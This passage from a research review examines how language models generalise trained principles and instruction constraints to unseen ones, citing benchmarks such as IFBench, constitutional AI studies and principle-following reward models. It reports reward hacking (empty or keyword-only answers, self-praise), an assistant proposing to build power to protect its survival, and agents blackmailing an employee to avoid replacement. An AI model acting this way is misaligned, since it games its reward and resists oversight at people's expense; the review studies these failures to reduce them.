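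The most useful result for our question comes from four versions of the model, which differed in whether their training data contained varied messages and responses written for those messages. All four versions were scored on the unseen messages.

| System message in training | Responses in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 |
| The same standard message every time | Generally helpful | 3.87 |
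| None | Written for varied messages | 4.01 |
| Varied messages | Written for varied messages | 4.17 |

The total improvement from the first row to the last is 0.29 points. Nearly half of it, 0.13 points, appears even when training leaves out the messages that the responses were written for. That part must come from the responses themselves, which may be richer or more detailed, because the model could not have learned to connect them with messages it never saw. The remaining 0.16 points depend on having the messages in training, so they are the better estimate of how much conditional following improved.

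Another test supports this division. Lee and colleagues removed the system message from the prompt but still had the judge score responses against the user's stated values. Janus's score fell only slightly, while Mistral 7B Instruct's fell much more. Janus must therefore write responses that suit many users even when it has no information about them. Its responses are also longer than those of Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-4 Turbo. But the system message does affect what Janus writes. Its responses to the same instruction under three different messages overlapped less in wording than the other two models' did, although the differences were small.

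Lee and colleagues report no scores on the training messages, so a gain ratio can't be calculated for Janus either. The unseen messages combine the same four broad concerns as the training data (style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness), so most of them are similar to messages Janus was trained on.

### New formats, positions and policies

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) puts the same kind of instructions in either the system message or the user's message and uses a program to check the responses. Most of the commercial models tested did worse when the instructions were in the system message. Finetuning that included examples with system messages greatly improved performance on those instructions but made little difference when the instructions came from the user. A model that follows new principles in one part of the prompt may therefore need separate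 training to follow them in another.

*A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) tests instructions that differ from the training ones in both form and content. The models describe how a recorded speaker sounds. The training instructions mostly ask for descriptions in ordinary prose, while the 36 unseen ones include some that require strict data formats, set word limits, ask for numerical ratings or tell the model to act as a call-centre evaluator. A judge scores each response from 1 to 10. This design could detect a model that has only learned to write good descriptions, because even a good description is wrong when the instruction asks for a number.

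*SafePyramid* (2026) applies a similar idea to guard models, which check conversations for policy violations. It pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies containing 61,699 rules. One of its levels uses unfamiliar policy frameworks, so a model has to apply the policy in the prompt instead of what it learned about safety in earlier training. Scores for individual rules show which ones a model misapplies, unlike a single verdict on a whole constitution.

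## Experiments in which a program checks unseen constraints

A verifiable constraint is an instruction that a program can check, such as "use at most 40 words", whereas a principle such as "philosophical" needs a judge. Suppose a model is told to summarise the weight-loss post in at most 40 words and to include the number 28 exactly once. A program can check both conditions and return a pass or a fail. A more fluent summary gets no extra credit, and the same summary always gets the same result. The model's score is the share of its responses that pass, so it does not depend on how weak a comparison model is.

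These experiments cover a narrower range of principles. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which describes a way to train models on several constraints at once, lists as a limitation that automatic checkers do not naturally extend to subjective or stylistic constraints. Most of SAMI's principles are of that kind.

### From 25 familiar constraints to 58 new ones

The most popular test with verifiable constraints is IFEval, a 2023 test with 25 constraint templates covering features such as length, keywords and format. By 2025, many leading models scored above 80 per cent, including some with only 2 billion parameters. But developers often generated training data from the same 25 templates, so a high score might only mean that a model had practised those templates.

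*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new constraints in 300 prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another allows only words whose length is a prime number, and a third requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed. Most of the requests come from real, previously unpublished chatbot conversations. Human annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. Most leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 per cent.

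Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between scores on the old and new constraints is weak evidence for this on its own, because they also chose the new constraints to be challenging. A model trained on neither set would probably still fail more often when asked to use words whose lengths are prime numbers than when given a word limit. Measuring how both scores change when a model trains on only one set is more informative.

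### Training with a program as the scorer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses the checking program during training. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from an existing finetuning dataset and added one or more constraints to each. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the program checks every response against every constraint. A response's reward is a weighted sum of its passes, so nobody has to write a good answer or judge which of two is better. The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as in Reflect-Reasoning.

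The training constraints came from IFEval's 25 templates and from IFTrain, a set of 29 more that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote. IFEval therefore measures how well a model follows constraints it was trained on, and IFBench how well it follows new ones. The main experiment used TÜLU 3 8B, an openly available model whose developers released its intermediate versions. The last column shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge rates answers to ordinary requests.

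| Version of TÜLU 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO, before constraint training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Finished model, as released | 82.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| After DPO and constraint training | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. This understates the gain because it uses the finished model as the baseline, while the training started from the version in the first row. The paper's tables give 44.6 instead of 45.9, and the calculations below use 44.6.

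Measured from the right starting point, the model gained 11.1 points on learned constraints (IFEval) and 19.1 on new ones (IFBench), a gain ratio of 1.7. The IFEval score had little room to rise, so the larger gain on IFBench does not mean training helped more with new constraints. Training removed 59 per cent of the remaining failures on IFEval and 26 per cent of those on IFBench, less than half the share. Transfer was substantial but incomplete, and the size of the shortfall depends on the choice of measure.

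Some of the new constraints are also very close to the training ones. Both IFTrain and IFBench have a constraint that a given keyword must be the m-th word of the n-th sentence. IFTrain has a constraint that requires a palindrome, and IFBench has one that requires at least ten. Both also have a constraint that requires the model to copy a span, located by character positions in IFTrain and by word positions in IFBench. These constraints test little more than whether a model can handle a new wording or a new number. The published scores by type do not separate them from constraints that differ more from the training ones.

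| Type of IFBench constraint | Before constraint training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

Word constraints improved most. This group includes the keyword-position and palindrome constraints, so part of the improvement may be due to their similarity to the training set.

### Which training choices helped

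Pyatkin and colleagues varied the training to see what transfer depends on. They began with the 29 IFTrain templates and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25. The number made less difference to the IFBench score, though they report that a larger and more varied set helped there too.

Training on prompts that combined several constraints also helped. The best results came from using up to five or six constraints per prompt, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

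Another experiment kept the constraints the same and changed only the numbers in them. For instance, the limit on sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. Models trained on separate ranges consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test range, so what they learned about a constraint such as "at most N sentences" did not carry over fully to new values of N. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as those trained on the test range, and often better.

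Leaving a whole category of constraints out of training lowered the IFEval score most when the category was length or keywords. Leaving out letter case or format made almost no difference, and the model still scored 89.65 per cent. The starting model already passed 83 per cent of case constraints and 94 per cent of format constraints, compared with 69 per cent of length constraints, so it had less to learn about case and format. The high score is therefore weak evidence of transfer from the remaining categories.

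They also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and constraints, with one passing and one failing response in each DPO pair.

| Starting version and method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After instruction finetuning, then DPO | 76.9% | 25.2% |
| After instruction finetuning, then GRPO | 85.8% | 28.6% |
| After earlier DPO, then DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
| After earlier DPO, then GRPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |

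GRPO is 9 to 10 points better on IFEval but only 1 to 3 points better on IFBench. IFBench has 300 prompts, so each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and it is uncertain whether GRPO's clear advantage on learned constraints extends to new ones. All four IFBench scores are also far below the main run's 44.6, and Pyatkin and colleagues do not explain why.

The best scores on new constraints came from models that started with only pretraining and learned to reason before answering. Trained this way, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1 per cent on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for TÜLU, which is built on the same Llama model, but it scored 4 points lower than TÜLU on IFEval. The runs also differ in starting point and permitted length, so the improvement on IFBench cannot be credited to reasoning alone.

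### Variety of rules, and rules that change

The benefit of varied constraints fits an older result. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained very small models from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. A rule might be to replace "iss" with "art", which turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". Every model trained on a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, however many examples they had of each, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did.

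The kind of rule mattered too. Models trained only on highly regular strings, such as "aaabbbccc", scored zero on less regular ones. Training on a mix of three kinds of regularity made transfer possible. *Only-IF* (2024), a fuller version of the work, finetuned the pretrained Mistral 7B to apply algebraic identities. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more distinct rules again improved results on unseen rules.

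The threshold of several hundred rules probably does not apply to ordinary finetuning. Pyatkin and colleagues used only 54 training templates, and SAMI used 15 principles, yet both reported gains on unseen ones. This is probably because their models had already learned what most instructions mean during pretraining, whereas a model trained from scratch on strings has to learn from the rules themselves that it should apply a rule at all.

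Finetuning on a single rule can even destroy an ability the model had. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. One group of models learned from example answers (supervised finetuning, or SFT) and another from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results.

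| Task under the changed rule | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are the share of single steps that were correct. The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 per cent is what we would expect if the finetuned model kept giving compass directions after the prompt told it to use "left" and "right". It would then have learned a fixed trait instead of learning to follow whatever rule the prompt gave. Nothing in the training data discouraged this, because the rule never changed and the model could ignore it and still answer correctly.

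The training data may matter as much as the training method, to which Chu and colleagues attribute the difference. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT models keep applying the training rule when every training example uses the same instructions. When the training prompts varied, SFT generalised strongly to unseen variants of the instructions. This supports SAMI's practice of varying the constitution for the same post.

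### Passing the check without answering the request

Constraint training lowered TÜLU's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3 per cent. Pyatkin and colleagues' paper includes an example of how this can happen, in which the prompt is a question about how much a flower shop should cut its prices, with added constraints on length, highlighting and keywords. The trained model responds with only the keywords in bold, repeated over and over. It is rewarded for this because the program doesn't check whether the response solves the problem. Raising the measured reward at the expense of the intended task is called reward hacking.

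Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured how much this kind of training lowers the quality of answers. They trained five models (Qwen models in four settings and TÜLU). The average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 per cent, while a judge's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The rating fell by 2.1 points on prompts that a model passed only after training, and by 1.3 points even on prompts that it passed both before and after.

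They trace the problem to a missing term. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is high when the response satisfies the constraint, which is what the program rewards. The program ignores the second factor, which is high when the response is a likely answer to the request alone. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, adds a small bonus when a response passes at least one constraint and its likelihood falls within a range. The lower limit is the likelihood of the starting model's response to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its response to the request without the constraint. Responses above the range get no bonus, because simply rewarding high likelihood had produced long, repetitive text.

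CALIF kept the average rating at 4.6, but the IFBench score rose by only 7.7 points, to 34.6 per cent, instead of by 18. TÜLU shows the same trade-off. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, a separate model that scores general quality, TÜLU's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6 per cent, but its IFBench score was only 30. TÜLU also reached 30 per cent on IFBench with CALIF, and 27 and 28 per cent when two kinds of judge supplied the bonus. The two papers used different settings, but these results suggest that much of TÜLU's 19-point gain on new constraints depended on training that let it neglect the request.

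Yoon and colleagues found the largest gains on word constraints, along with the largest fall in quality and much shorter responses. In one example, the model was asked to explain some code without using any word more than five times. The trained model answered only "config", which satisfies the constraint. Very short answers satisfy many word constraints, so the rise from 7 to 48 per cent in Pyatkin and colleagues' results need not mean that the model learned to handle words better.

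The gains on program-checked constraints also did not carry over to other kinds of instruction. Yoon and colleagues tested the models on three benchmarks with broader criteria. Ordinary constraint training beat the starting model in only 14 of 45 combinations of model and measure, while CALIF beat it in 40. TÜLU's scores on ComplexBench, one of the three benchmarks, are an example of this pattern.

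| What the criterion concerns | Starting model | Constraint training | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 51.4% | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| Word use | 58.5% | 54.2% | 63.8% |
| Meaning | 60.8% | 56.4% | 64.8% |
| Usefulness and accuracy | 58.9% | 50.0% | 58.6% |

Ordinary constraint training improved only format and length, the criterion closest to the training constraints. The results for CALIF show that training on the same constraints can also help models follow instructions about meaning, provided the reward does not encourage empty answers.

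### Combining programs with judges

Another remedy is to train on both kinds of instruction. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used only five types of constraint in training. A program checked length, keywords and format, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged content and style. On IFEval, the trained version of TÜLU improved on most types of constraint, including types outside those five, although it gained more on types it had practised. Its score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.9 to 22.0 per cent instead of falling, but *VERIF* started from an earlier version of TÜLU, which had much more room to improve on that test.

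They also trained versions with only part of the reward. CFBench, in the last column, covers a broad range of constraint types.

| Reward in training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4% | 63.0% |
| Program, for checkable constraints only | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Judge, for content and style only | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Both | 84.5% | 72.0% |

Rewarding only content and style raised the score on IFEval, where a program checks every constraint, by 8 points. Rewarding only checkable constraints lowered the broader score by 4 points. Transfer thus seems easier from judged instructions to checkable ones than the other way round. But about 78 per cent of the constraints in the data were judged, so the judge also supplied far more of the training signal. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives some independent support, reporting that training on checklists marked by a language model substantially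 improved IFEval scores, although the rule-based checker was not used in training.

### IFBench scores in 2026

Commercial models now do much better on the 58 constraints. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking, puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3 per cent. Ai2, which developed IFBench, reported in May 2026 that recent Gemini models scored 77 to 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 75.9, while the leading Claude models scored between 54 and 59. These rankings do not follow general ability, since Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index. A member of its staff explains that training for coding and tool use rarely improves instruction following.

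The rankings may also reflect which part of the prompt a model prioritises. Yoon and colleagues had three judges rate current models' answers to IFBench prompts. All the models answered well without the constraint, but adding it lowered the quality of their answers, most of all in the models with the highest pass rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, satisfied a constraint requiring exactly five numbers by writing little more than the digits 0 to 4. That answer scored 2.0, compared with 9.3 for its answer to the same request without the constraint.

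High scores in 2026 are uncertain evidence of transfer because the constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, and nobody outside the company that built a model knows whether it was trained on them.

### Why a gap appears here but not in summarisation

SAMI's win rates were about the same for learned and held-out principles, while TÜLU scored 92 per cent on learned constraints and 45 per cent on new ones. Much of this contrast arises because SAMI's win rate measures improvement over the earlier model, whereas TÜLU's pass rate measures how often the trained model meets the constraints.

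The TÜLU results can be converted into win rates. Suppose a judge sees only whether each response passes and calls it a tie, worth half a win, when both pass or both fail. The trained model's win rate is then

W = 50 + (p₁ − p₀) / 2

where p₀ and p₁ are the percentages that pass before and after training. On IFEval, this gives 50 + 11.1/2, or about 56 per cent. On IFBench, it gives 50 + 19.1/2, or about 60 per cent. Measured as SAMI was (60 and 63 per cent without reasoning), the program-checked experiment would show no gap either. And since nobody measured how often SAMI's summaries were sarcastic or philosophical enough to satisfy a fixed standard, a large gap in level could exist there too.

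The type of instruction probably also matters, though this is an inference. Text made only of words with prime-number lengths is rare in pretraining data, unlike text in SAMI's styles. A model may understand such a constraint and still be unable to follow it, because it processes tokens rather than individual letters. TÜLU's starting scores of 7 per cent on word constraints and 45 per cent on counting constraints are consistent with this. Many of the counting constraints require only a minimum number of pronouns, names or different words, which ordinary prose often contains anyway. Styles also allow partial success, since a slightly more sarcastic summary can win a comparison, whereas a text with one word too many fails its constraint completely.

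Using a judge may also hide failures of this sort. Peng and colleagues tested checkers on a different benchmark, also called IFBench, using pairs of responses in which one broke a constraint. When the broken constraint concerned length, format or keywords, QwQ-32B identified the better response in 31.5 per cent of pairs, and a program did so in 60.6 per cent. When it concerned style or content, QwQ-32B succeeded in 48.1 per cent and the program in 13.2 per cent. Rates can fall below 50 per cent presumably because a checker can give both responses the same mark. A judge scoring the 58 new constraints would have missed many of the failures that the program caught.

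No experiment has separated these explanations. The SAMI and TÜLU studies differ in model, training method, task, instructions and scoring. IFBench is also deliberately difficult, whereas SAMI's held-out principles came from the same list as the learned ones.

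## Rules left out of a constitution that is trained into the model

In the experiments described so far, the test prompt stated the new principle or constraint. Developers also train models on a constitution that is not included in the finished model's prompt. Such a model may still behave in line with a rule that the constitution left out, but it cannot be following that rule as an instruction, because the prompt doesn't state it.

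### How constitutional AI works

The best-known method of this kind is constitutional AI. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used it to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They wrote around ten principles and started from an assistant trained only to be helpful.

In the first stage, the assistant answers a request designed to provoke a harmful response. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. Bai and colleagues then use a prompt based on a principle to have the assistant identify what is harmful or illegal about its answer, and it replies that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. They next prompt it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking. The critique and rewrite can be repeated several times, each time with a principle drawn at random. Bai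 and colleagues then finetune a pretrained model on the original request and the last revision, leaving out the critiques and principles.

In the second stage, the finetuned model writes two responses to each harmful request, and a language model chooses the one that fits a principle better. These choices and human judgements of helpfulness are used to train a preference model that scores responses. Reinforcement learning then makes the finetuned model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The principle appears in the prompt of the model that chooses, but never in the finetuned model's prompt.

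The finished assistant therefore responds to a request in the same way whichever rule a researcher wants to test. Success on a left-out rule shows that a trait learned under other rules has generalised enough to satisfy this one. It is not evidence of conditional following, which Bell and colleagues train for.

### Fifteen principles trained, 58 tested

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained on different numbers of principles. Both started from a finetuned Llama 3 8B and trained on 11,230 conversations from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The preferred response in each conversation depended on a principle drawn from Anthropic's 58 for one model and from a set of 15 for the other. The training method, odds ratio preference optimisation, makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, without any critique or revision.

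A statistical procedure chose the 15 principles. It groups principles that tend to lead to the same choice of response, then keeps those that are stable members of their group and not redundant. The 15 are therefore meant to represent the whole list, and many of the 43 left out should closely resemble one of them.

Both trained models and the starting model answered 300 test requests with no principle in the prompt. A separate Llama 3 8B then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's under each of the 58 principles. The paper gives results for the ten principles with the highest win rates and the ten with the lowest. The second model was trained without half of these twenty.

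| Principle held out from the 15-principle model | Prefers the response that | Framing | Model trained on 58 | Model trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Advisory Caution | Does not suggest medical authority | Negative | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Minimal Assumptions | Assumes least about the user | Negative | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Power Aversion | Shows less desire for power | Negative | 57.7% | 60.0% |
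| Triple H | Is most harmless, helpful and honest | Positive | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Child-Safe Content | Is most suitable for children | Positive | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| Equality Respect | Is least racist, sexist or discriminatory | Negative | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Human Rights Respect | Respects rights such as work and education | Positive | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Helpful Honesty | Is most helpful, honest and harmless | Positive | 33.7% | 32.0% |
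| AI Representation | Presents the assistant accurately as an AI | Positive | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| Friendly Response | Is friendly and socially acceptable | Positive | 25.7% | 23.3% |

Leaving these ten principles out of training made no visible difference. The model trained on them averages 45.2 per cent, compared with 45.3 for the model trained without them. The two models differ by no more than 4 points on any single principle, which could easily be chance with 300 comparisons.

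Both averages are below 50 per cent, meaning the judge preferred the starting model, so this result doesn't show that a benefit from training transferred to new principles. Across all 58 principles, the two models averaged 45.5 and 45.9 per cent. The 15-principle model's average on all 43 held-out principles must also be below 50, unless the five learned principles without published results averaged less than about 13 per cent. On the twenty published principles, its gain ratio would be 0.89, the same as for CoSAlign's Llama model, but here both numbers in the ratio are losses against the starting model.

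Training on a principle did not ensure a good score either. Both models did worst on "Ethical Sensitivity", a principle they had trained on that asks for moral awareness without a condescending tone. They won 23.3 and 21.0 per cent of comparisons on it. The second model did well on medical caution, although none of its 15 principles mentions medicine. It did badly on human rights, even though several of the principles concern rights and freedoms.

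Both models probably picked up the general style of the HH-RLHF responses, regardless of which principles were used to choose between them. That style may suit "Minimal Assumptions" but not "Friendly Response". Training a third model on the same conversations, with the preferred responses chosen at random, would have tested this. The style cannot simply be a habit of refusing, because both models did better than the starting model on a benchmark of needless refusals. Training also made both models harder to trick into harmful answers, and the shorter constitution was enough for this. On the jailbreak benchmark, the starting model scored 0.447, the 58-principle model 0.580 and the 15-principle model 0.679.

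### Negative rules and a small judge

Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that the trained models do well on specific, negatively framed principles, which name something to avoid, and badly on abstract, positive ones. Eight of the ten best principles are negatively framed, and eight of the ten worst are positively framed. The researchers suggest that models handle clear rules more easily because they cannot adjust for context and intent as people do.

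"Equality Respect" and "Ethical Sensitivity" are clear exceptions to the pattern, since both are negatively framed. The explanation is also doubtful, because the trained models had no principle to interpret when they answered. Framing could have affected which responses were favoured in training, or it could have affected the judge's decisions. The second possibility is a serious problem because the judge is so small.

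"Triple H" and "Helpful Honesty" list the same three qualities in a different order. The judge compared the same pairs of responses under both, but the 15-principle model won 58 per cent of comparisons under one and 32 per cent under the other. This 26-point difference, from wording alone, is large enough to account for much of the gap between the best and worst principles. The same held-out rule therefore counts as a success in one row of the table and a failure in another.

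Kyrychenko and colleagues checked the judge on 50 examples written to test particular principles. It picked the intended response 90 per cent of the time with the right principle and 77 per cent of the time with a principle meant for a different question. They attribute the 77 per cent mostly to principles that also applied to other questions, but the judge may also often pick the same response regardless of the principle.

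### One broad principle in place of specific rules

An earlier Anthropic experiment replaced specific rules with a broad one. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied five traits that an assistant might express, namely desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They wrote four principles against each trait and had a model generate nearly 20,000 questions about each trait. An assistant wrote two answers to every question, and a 175-billion-parameter pretrained model chose between them according to one of the principles. The researchers then trained a preference model on these choices.

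Kundu and colleagues tested this preference model on 14 traits beyond the five, including narcissism, psychopathy and a desire for wealth. They report that it recognised statements expressing each trait reasonably well. The model is not shown any principle when it scores an answer, so the tendency it learned in training to score the five traits low extended to related statements. Some of the new traits, such as a desire to acquire resources, were close to the original five, but psychopathy was less so.

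They then kept the questions and answers and changed only the principles used to choose between them. The new constitution had nine versions of one idea, that the response should be good for humanity. The resulting preference model nearly matched the one trained on specific principles on some traits. It was weakest on self-identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because that trait's link to humanity's good is less obvious. The broad constitution worked only for preference models with 175 billion parameters, not for the next size down, 52 billion.

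In this experiment, unlike in a test such as SAMI's, the generalisation happened in the model that chose the answers. That model had the broad principle in its prompt and had to infer that an answer expressing a desire for power was bad for humanity. Because the questions still targeted power and self-preservation, the preference model could then learn from many examples about power, even though no principle mentioned power.

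Kundu and colleagues also trained assistants with these preference models. One used the broad constitution together with human judgements of helpfulness, while another used Anthropic's ordinary harmlessness principles. The ordinary principles did not generalise enough to stop the second assistant from expressing the problematic traits. When a user asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, its suggestions included building its own power to deter others. The assistant trained on the broad constitution said it would not use deception or harm to ensure its survival.

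Training on the broad constitution also helped with ordinary harms. People who chatted with the assistants judged the one trained on it nearly as harmless as the one trained on explicit harmlessness principles. But it was also more neutral than a developer might want. It declined to give an opinion when asked whether it would say that the country should welcome immigrants, and it was similarly neutral on most other subjects. A version trained without the helpfulness data became evasive.

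Specific rules were still somewhat better at discouraging the traits they named, and Kundu and colleagues conclude that detailed constitutions give finer control over particular harms. They also warn that the model has to interpret a broad principle itself, and that its interpretation may depend on the culture and language of the pretraining data and may fail unpredictably.

### Situations that the constitution does not mention

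More recent work mostly tests new situations instead of new rules. In one set of tests, an AI agent working for a fictional company learns that it will be replaced and can blackmail an employee to prevent this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The constitution does not directly mention such scenarios, and the stories were not specifically about blackmail. But almost any ethical constitution implies a ban on blackmail, so the model had to apply a familiar value in a new situation.

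They also compared training data similar to the tests with data very different from them. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22 per cent of cases on average across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered this only to 15 per cent. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger dataset of that kind lowered it to about 1 per cent. A dataset in which the AI advises users about their own dilemmas did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text.

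The two kinds of data differed more in a broader automated audit, where Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce bad behaviour, while the model trained on advice did best. A low blackmail rate can therefore show that a model has learned to handle one kind of scenario, but it is weak evidence of how the model will behave in situations that neither the training nor the test covers. The developer was testing its own models, but the comparison is more credible because the result was unfavourable to its first approach.

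Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran a better-controlled experiment on how a trait spreads. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different model specification, which describes how a model should behave. One specification explained a set of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy then favoured affordable items in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American political positions.

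The conversations were identical, so the difference must come from the documents. The same examples fitted more than one rule, as in Kripke's argument. But the documents stated each value explicitly, so only the subjects were new to the model.

Li and colleagues also tested three versions of a specification with five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the reasons for them, and a third added many subrules and matched the second in length. Reasons and subrules both reduced harmful behaviour in scenarios like the blackmail test, but reasons were better at stopping the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5 32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20 per cent with the bare rules to 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with reasons. Explaining a rule may thus help a model more in unforeseen cases than listing more cases does, at least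 for this kind of error.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that models with 9 to 31 billion parameters remained risk-averse in settings unlike their training, and that the amount of training text mattered far more than the other choices tested. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains a model's behaviour and its stated principles to agree, is closer to a test of left-out rules. Agreement improved on held-out principles and held-out categories of request. It improved whether the training changed the behaviour, the stated principles or both, so higher agreement can also mean that the model describes its existing behaviour more accurately.

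## Reward models that apply principles they were not trained on

A reward model, such as the preference model in constitutional AI, scores responses for use in reinforcement learning. Developers usually train one on pairs of responses to the same prompt, after a person or another model has marked the better one in each pair. If X₁ is the better response to prompt Q and X₂ the worse one, the loss is

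−log σ(S(Q, X₁) − S(Q, X₂))

where S is the score and σ turns a difference between scores into a probability. A reward model of this kind has fixed preferences. If it scores a chatty summary of the weight-loss post above a technical one, it does so for every user. A principle-following reward model instead computes S(P, Q, X), the score of response X to prompt Q under principle P. The technical summary should score higher when P is "scientific" and lower when P is the antithesis.

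If S also works for principles outside its training, a developer can train a model on a new principle by writing it down, with no new preference labels. Measurement depends on the same ability. GPT-4 served as S when it judged SAMI's summaries, and a win rate on "philosophical" means little unless the judge can tell which of two summaries is more philosophical.

Suppose a judge picks the right response with probability a and its errors are random. The measured win rate is then

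W = 50 + (2a − 1)(T − 50)

where T is the true win rate in per cent. With a true win rate of 70 per cent, a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time reports 66, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time reports 62. If the first figure applied to learned principles and the second to held-out ones, the gain ratio would come out at 12/16, or 0.75, although the benefit had transferred completely. Random errors can only shrink a lead. Systematic ones, such as a taste for longer responses, can create one.

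### New principles during reinforcement learning

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used this idea before SAMI, training a reward model that takes a list of principles along with the prompt and the response. To make the training data, a finetuned model chose between two of its own responses under one principle at a time. Each training example combined several principles, some replaced by negative versions much like SAMI's antitheses. Only the principle on which the two responses differed most determined which one was labelled better.

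During reinforcement learning, the model being trained learned to hack the reward by giving general advice instead of solutions, praising its own responses and adding unnecessary teaching examples. The usual fix is to collect new human preferences and retrain the reward model. Sun and colleagues instead wrote one new principle against each habit and added it to the reward model's prompt.

The test of the new principles used pairs of responses from HH-RLHF with a sentence of self-praise added. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the better response.

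| Principles in the reward model's prompt | Original pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| None (an earlier version with fixed preferences) | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Harmlessness | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| Helpfulness | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| New ones, such as not commenting on one's own response | 69.8% | 89.8% |

Judging by the scores, the sentence was attached to the worse response. Under ordinary principles, the reward model preferred the response with the sentence even more often than the version with fixed preferences did, and the new principles reversed this without retraining. But 89.8 per cent is well above the 69.8 per cent for the same pairs without the added sentence, so the reward model was mostly detecting the sentence, which is much easier than recognising a philosophical summary, for example.

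Sun and colleagues also trained Llama 2 70B separately under principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each set raised the matching score on a multiple-choice test by 2 or 3 points. The honesty principles raised the helpfulness score as much as the helpfulness principles did, so the choice of principles did not control very precisely which score rose.

### RewardAnything and its fifty unseen principles

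Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a systematic test on new principles, which SALMON lacked. For this benchmark, called RABench, they collected 200 principles by hand and sorted them into five categories: content, logic, structure, style and tone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model, also called RewardAnything, on 150 of the principles and kept the other 50 for the benchmark. The benchmark prompts also came from different datasets than the training prompts. They do not report how similar the 50 principles are to the 150.

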